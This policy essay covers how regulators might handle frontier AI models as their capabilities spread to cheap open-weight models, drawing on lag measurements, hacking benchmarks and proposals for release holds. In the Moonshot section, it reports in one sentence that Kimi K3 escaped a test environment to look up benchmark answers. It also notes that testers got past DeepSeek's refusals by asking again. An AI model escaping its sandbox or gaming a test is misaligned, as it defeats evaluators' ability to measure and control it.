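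Ending some duties makes more sense than ending all of them. Ash's developer could stop running broad new evaluations and hiring outside evaluators, since two years of use have probably revealed most of what Ash can do. But it should keep refusing dangerous requests, monitoring use, protecting the weights and reporting serious incidents until it can show that the danger has passed, for example because water companies have fixed the flaws that Ash could exploit. A company that already does this for its newer models would pay little extra to include an old one. If Ash's developer took it off the market, the only remaining duty would be to guard the weights or delete them.

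This would require a different test for leaving the tier. Under the Commission's current test, a model can leave because others have overtaken it, even if nobody has dealt with the danger it poses. A better law would use compute to decide which models enter the tier, but would require evidence about a model's danger before letting it leave. Ash's developer could still object that it had to keep guarding Ash while the developer of Hazel, a more capable model, had no such duty, but that is a good reason to extend the duty to Hazel.

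## What should happen when a frontier capability becomes cheap?

In the previous section, Ash's developer had to keep guarding an old model because attackers had no better model to use. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, guarding the old one achieves much less, and baseline rules have to cover the people who hold copies of the new one. A government can prepare for this only between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in an open-weight model.

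### How far behind are open-weight models?

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well to the publication of the open model's weights. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses one scale for all years. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

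An open model's lag is shortest on its release day, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are uncertain enough that the plausible ranges for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 (155 to 166) overlap.

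The lag in a specific dangerous skill matters more to a regulator. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

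| Source and date | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

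These figures may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train models to do well on tests they can see.

An average score can also hide a large gap in the most dangerous skill. According to CAISI, the American government's testing centre, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The score evidently includes credit for partial progress, because K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off.

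At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far on the networks, but on short tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude.

### Will the leaders' advantage shrink?

The first section introduced the "Meek Models" argument, which predicts that a developer with a fixed $1,000 budget will eventually come close to a leader whose spending keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues start from a formula for the error a language model makes in predicting text after training with C FLOP:

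error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no amount of training removes. Both developers begin with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Each year, both get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar from better hardware, and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

With these numbers, the formula gives a gap in error of about 0.12 after one year. The gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten, by which time the leader is spending about $340 million on each model and the other developer is still spending $1,000. The date of the peak depends heavily on how fast returns to compute diminish, and an older estimate of that rate puts the peak at about ten years.

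Under the same formulas, the cheap developer's lag behind the leader gets longer even as the difference in error gets smaller. After two years it is about one year behind, and after ten years it is 4.8 years behind. So the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI report aren't enough to tell whether the theory is right, and a regulator shouldn't take a long lag as proof that cheap models are harmless.

Leaders keep their advantage for longer on long tasks, because a model has to get every step right. If one model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and another 90%, the first will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time and the second 12%. AISI's results fit this pattern. The lag is longer on whole attacks than on short tasks, though AISI considers the evidence from whole attacks weaker because it comes from fewer tests.

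People who only want to run a model catch up faster than people who train one. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold each year, the slowest of several estimates. They also found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on a widely used knowledge test. This may not hold for models that learn by trial and error, as noted in the first section.

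The theory matters less for the handover than it seems, because a hobbyist doesn't have to train a dangerous model for $1,000 if a company with a far larger budget publishes one.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the company's Kimi K3 with much additional training in coding and hundreds of other areas. K3 had drawn attention in August by escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Before releasing the new model openly, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026) explains in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did not want to extend what freely available models could do.

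Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

By this test, the cuts did what Moonshot wanted. The full version would have been the best open-weight model in the table at hacking, and the released version is slightly worse than a model people could already download. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the full version's gain over K3. The rest of that gain probably came from general programming skill, which supports the earlier point that a law can't ban hacking ability without also banning good programming models.

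These are the company's own figures. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check them when it announced them, because the weights weren't yet public. The cuts may also be easy to reverse. Anyone with enough chips can train the model further on hacking tasks, and they would probably not become its provider under the European Commission's one-third rule.

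K3.1 Pro's tier is uncertain. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, K3 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it used 56 billion parameters per token, or 2% of the total. It would need to use ten times as many to exceed California's threshold of 10^26. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably a systemic-risk model in the EU and probably outside the American frontier tiers.

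One of its predecessors, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5 with an estimated training compute below both thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25.

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps from 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. A law could have demanded much more in those 12 days than it can now:

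| | While only Moonshot ran the model | Since the weights became public |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier tier | Test the model without its safeguards, assess the risks, monitor users, protect the weights, delay publication | Keep the risk assessment current, report incidents, monitor users of Moonshot's own service |
| Baseline rules | Duties for Moonshot's service and for companies that build on it | The same duties for every company that hosts or adapts a copy |
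| Criminal law | Prosecute users, with Moonshot's logs as evidence | Prosecute users, often without any logs |

If the model is in the EU's upper tier, the Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw it from the market. That would affect Moonshot's service and probably the larger European hosts, but not the copies on private machines.

### From frontier duties to a baseline rule

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" (explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this buffer to prepare is more realistic and less authoritarian than restricting access. She opposes the view that AI will make attacks on infrastructure or with new pathogens so much easier that governments must keep such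 models out of most people's hands. A capability gets harder to keep scarce every year as it gets cheaper, so the controls would have to reach more and more people, and eventually the owners of ordinary computers.

Pilz, Heim and Brown, whose advice is described in the first section, similarly want the leading companies to look for dangers and share what they find, and governments to use the warning to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to changing what models can do. Its framework covers measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards.

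Together, these proposals suggest a sequence of steps. Suppose the developer of Giant, a hypothetical frontier model, finds in January that Giant can break into hospital networks. The developer tells the regulator at once and releases Giant in April with strong safeguards.

The regulator then estimates when the ability will spread. AISI's range of four to seven months after release suggests that an open-weight model will have it between August and November. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less, so home users might have the ability by the following April. A cautious regulator plans for August, which gives hospitals seven months to prepare, compared with four if the developer had kept quiet until release. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, so duties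 to test and report models in internal use are especially valuable here. None of the frontier laws in the earlier sections makes anyone responsible for this estimate.

During those months, the developer gives hospitals' security teams early access to Giant, and they use it to find and fix weaknesses. The government pays for the work at hospitals that can't afford it. In August, a narrow baseline rule takes over. Any company that hosts a model able to pass the same hacking test, whoever made it, must keep logs, block obvious attacks and report serious misuse.

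A rule for hosts works while the models are large. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill more than forty consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, so most people who want to use it have to rent it from a host. When a much smaller model can do the same things, they will be able to run it themselves, and the rule will lose most of its effect. The defences have to be ready by then, because little else will be left except criminal law.

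### Should the law stop some releases?

A buffer helps only if the defences can be built in time. If they can't, the alternative is to keep the model's weights private.

The argument rests on the control developers give up when they publish a model's weights. That control matters because the refusals trained into a model are weak protection on their own. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. AISI concludes that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

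The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends that Britain adopt stronger safeguards for model releases that cannot be reversed. Its MPs worry particularly about cheap Chinese open-weight models. These are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards, and they could become embedded throughout the British economy.

One argument for this position is that a regulator who wrongly holds back a harmless model can still release it three months later, but can't correct the mistake of letting a dangerous one out.

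Opponents reply that the controls would be expensive and wouldn't work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares them with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for training a large model, but no similar bottleneck limits copying a trained one.

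Open models also do a great deal of good. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to anyone, and the supplier can't change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on phones with no signal.

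These examples argue strongly against broad restrictions on open models, but only weakly against a rule for the few with dangerous abilities. A sensible hacking test would not flag a cassava model. The serious harm would fall on users of the largest open models, who would wait longer for a cheaper alternative to the closed ones, and on defenders whose closed models refuse to help them.

A temporary hold on publishing the model's weights seems the best compromise. Before publication, a frontier developer would test the model with its refusals removed. If the model materially increased a danger that defences weren't ready for, the regulator could delay publication until a fixed date, and would have to justify any extension. The developer could publish earlier by removing the dangerous ability.

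Moonshot's own standard, that a release shouldn't go beyond what is already available, is a reasonable start, but it lets the limit rise with each release. If the best open model solves 86% of the tasks, the next developer can justify 87%, and the one after that 88%. The comparison needs a fixed reference, as in the EU's Code of Practice, and the regulator should raise that reference only when defences have improved.

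### Foreign developers and short warnings

A hold works only on developers who have to obey it, and the best open-weight models come from China. By Raschka's measure, the leading American open-weight model was about three months behind the leading Chinese one in December. If the United States alone had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers could have downloaded a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Washington has some influence over Kimi's developer, Moonshot, through chips, but in July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia processors, which suggests that this influence is limited.

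Chinese developers have shown some restraint without an order from a Western government. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, then delayed publishing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot cut its training material. An agreement on when to hold back weights might therefore be easier to reach than a general treaty on AI, since the companies already do some of this voluntarily, though they could stop with their next release.

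Time is the harder limit. The EU adopted its ban on tools for making abusive images in July 2026, and the ban took effect in December. That wait, which came after negotiations had ended, was about as long as the shortest lag AISI measured. A legislature that starts writing a baseline rule when a frontier company reports a capability will almost certainly finish too late. To act in time, it would have to pass the rule in advance, including the test and the duties, and let a regulator bring it into force.

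Defenders have even less time to deal with individual flaws. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before it reaches users' browsers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Several months' warning that models can do this helps Mozilla, which can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, but it is much less useful to a water company whose control system is updated once a year.

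In October 2026, disclosures of critical flaws, including in the programming language PHP, came so fast that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working, as more people help repair the internet, but expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. Software can be repaired remotely. If the capability were designing a new pathogen, defenders might need to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and no lag in the table is long enough for that. It is safer to keep such a capability out of any model whose weights a developer intends to publish.
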